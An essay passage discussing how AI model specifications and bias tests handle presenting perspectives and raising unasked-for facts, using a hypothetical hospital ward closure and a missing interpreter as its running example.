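Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of an earlier version, two of which concern contested questions: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". A model that can present *any* perspective will argue for the midwives when someone asks it to, but to satisfy the union rule it would have to present *every* perspective, and so mention the midwives unasked. Both headings are labelled "user-level", which suggests that a user could switch them off.

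Someone still has to decide which perspectives belong on the spectrum. Raters decide on X, and participants decided in Anthropic's experiment, after the researchers had removed some statements. With the Model Spec, OpenAI writes the rule and its model applies it to each question. In *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, TechRadar is sceptical that a company can separate "important context" from controversy, because people who disagree about a subject often disagree about which context is important.

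OpenAI has published a test of political bias. According to the news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the test measures whether ChatGPT expresses political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or presents only one side of a contested topic. The reporter complains that OpenAI never defines bias.

An answer could score well on the first two measures by saying very little. The third comes closer to measuring coverage, but it depends on which sides the tester has in mind, and an answer can present both sides of the closure without mentioning the interpreter. A good even-handedness score is therefore poor evidence of coverage, as OvertonBench's results also weakly suggested.

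### When an AI should raise something unasked

All of these rules are hardest to apply when a user doesn't ask what to consider. Suppose the board has already decided to close the ward and asks an AI to draft the announcement. The AI could write only what the board asked for, or it could add that some patients won't be able to talk to their doctors.

TechRadar describes a Model Spec example that favours the first response. If a user asks for help starting a tobacco company, ChatGPT should help without raising ethical questions the user didn't ask about. But the headings Mowshowitz lists also include "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". A woman who can't describe her symptoms during labour next winter faces real harm, though it may not be imminent.

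The public constitution leans toward surfacing more considerations. It requires the answer least likely to injure someone "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Taken literally, that would require a warning about almost anything and lead to long lists of warnings like those on drug labels.

Part of the difficulty disappears if the AI distinguishes facts from moral comments. The founder of a tobacco company already knows that smoking kills people and would learn nothing from a lecture. The board, however, may not know that the other hospital has no interpreter and, if told, could hire one before the move. Raising that fact leaves the decision with the board, which respects the autonomy that OpenAI wants to protect.

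Tests that ask a model to list considerations can't show whether it would raise them unprompted. A tester would have to ask for something else, such as the announcement or a bus timetable for the new hospital, and check whether the model mentions the interpreter.
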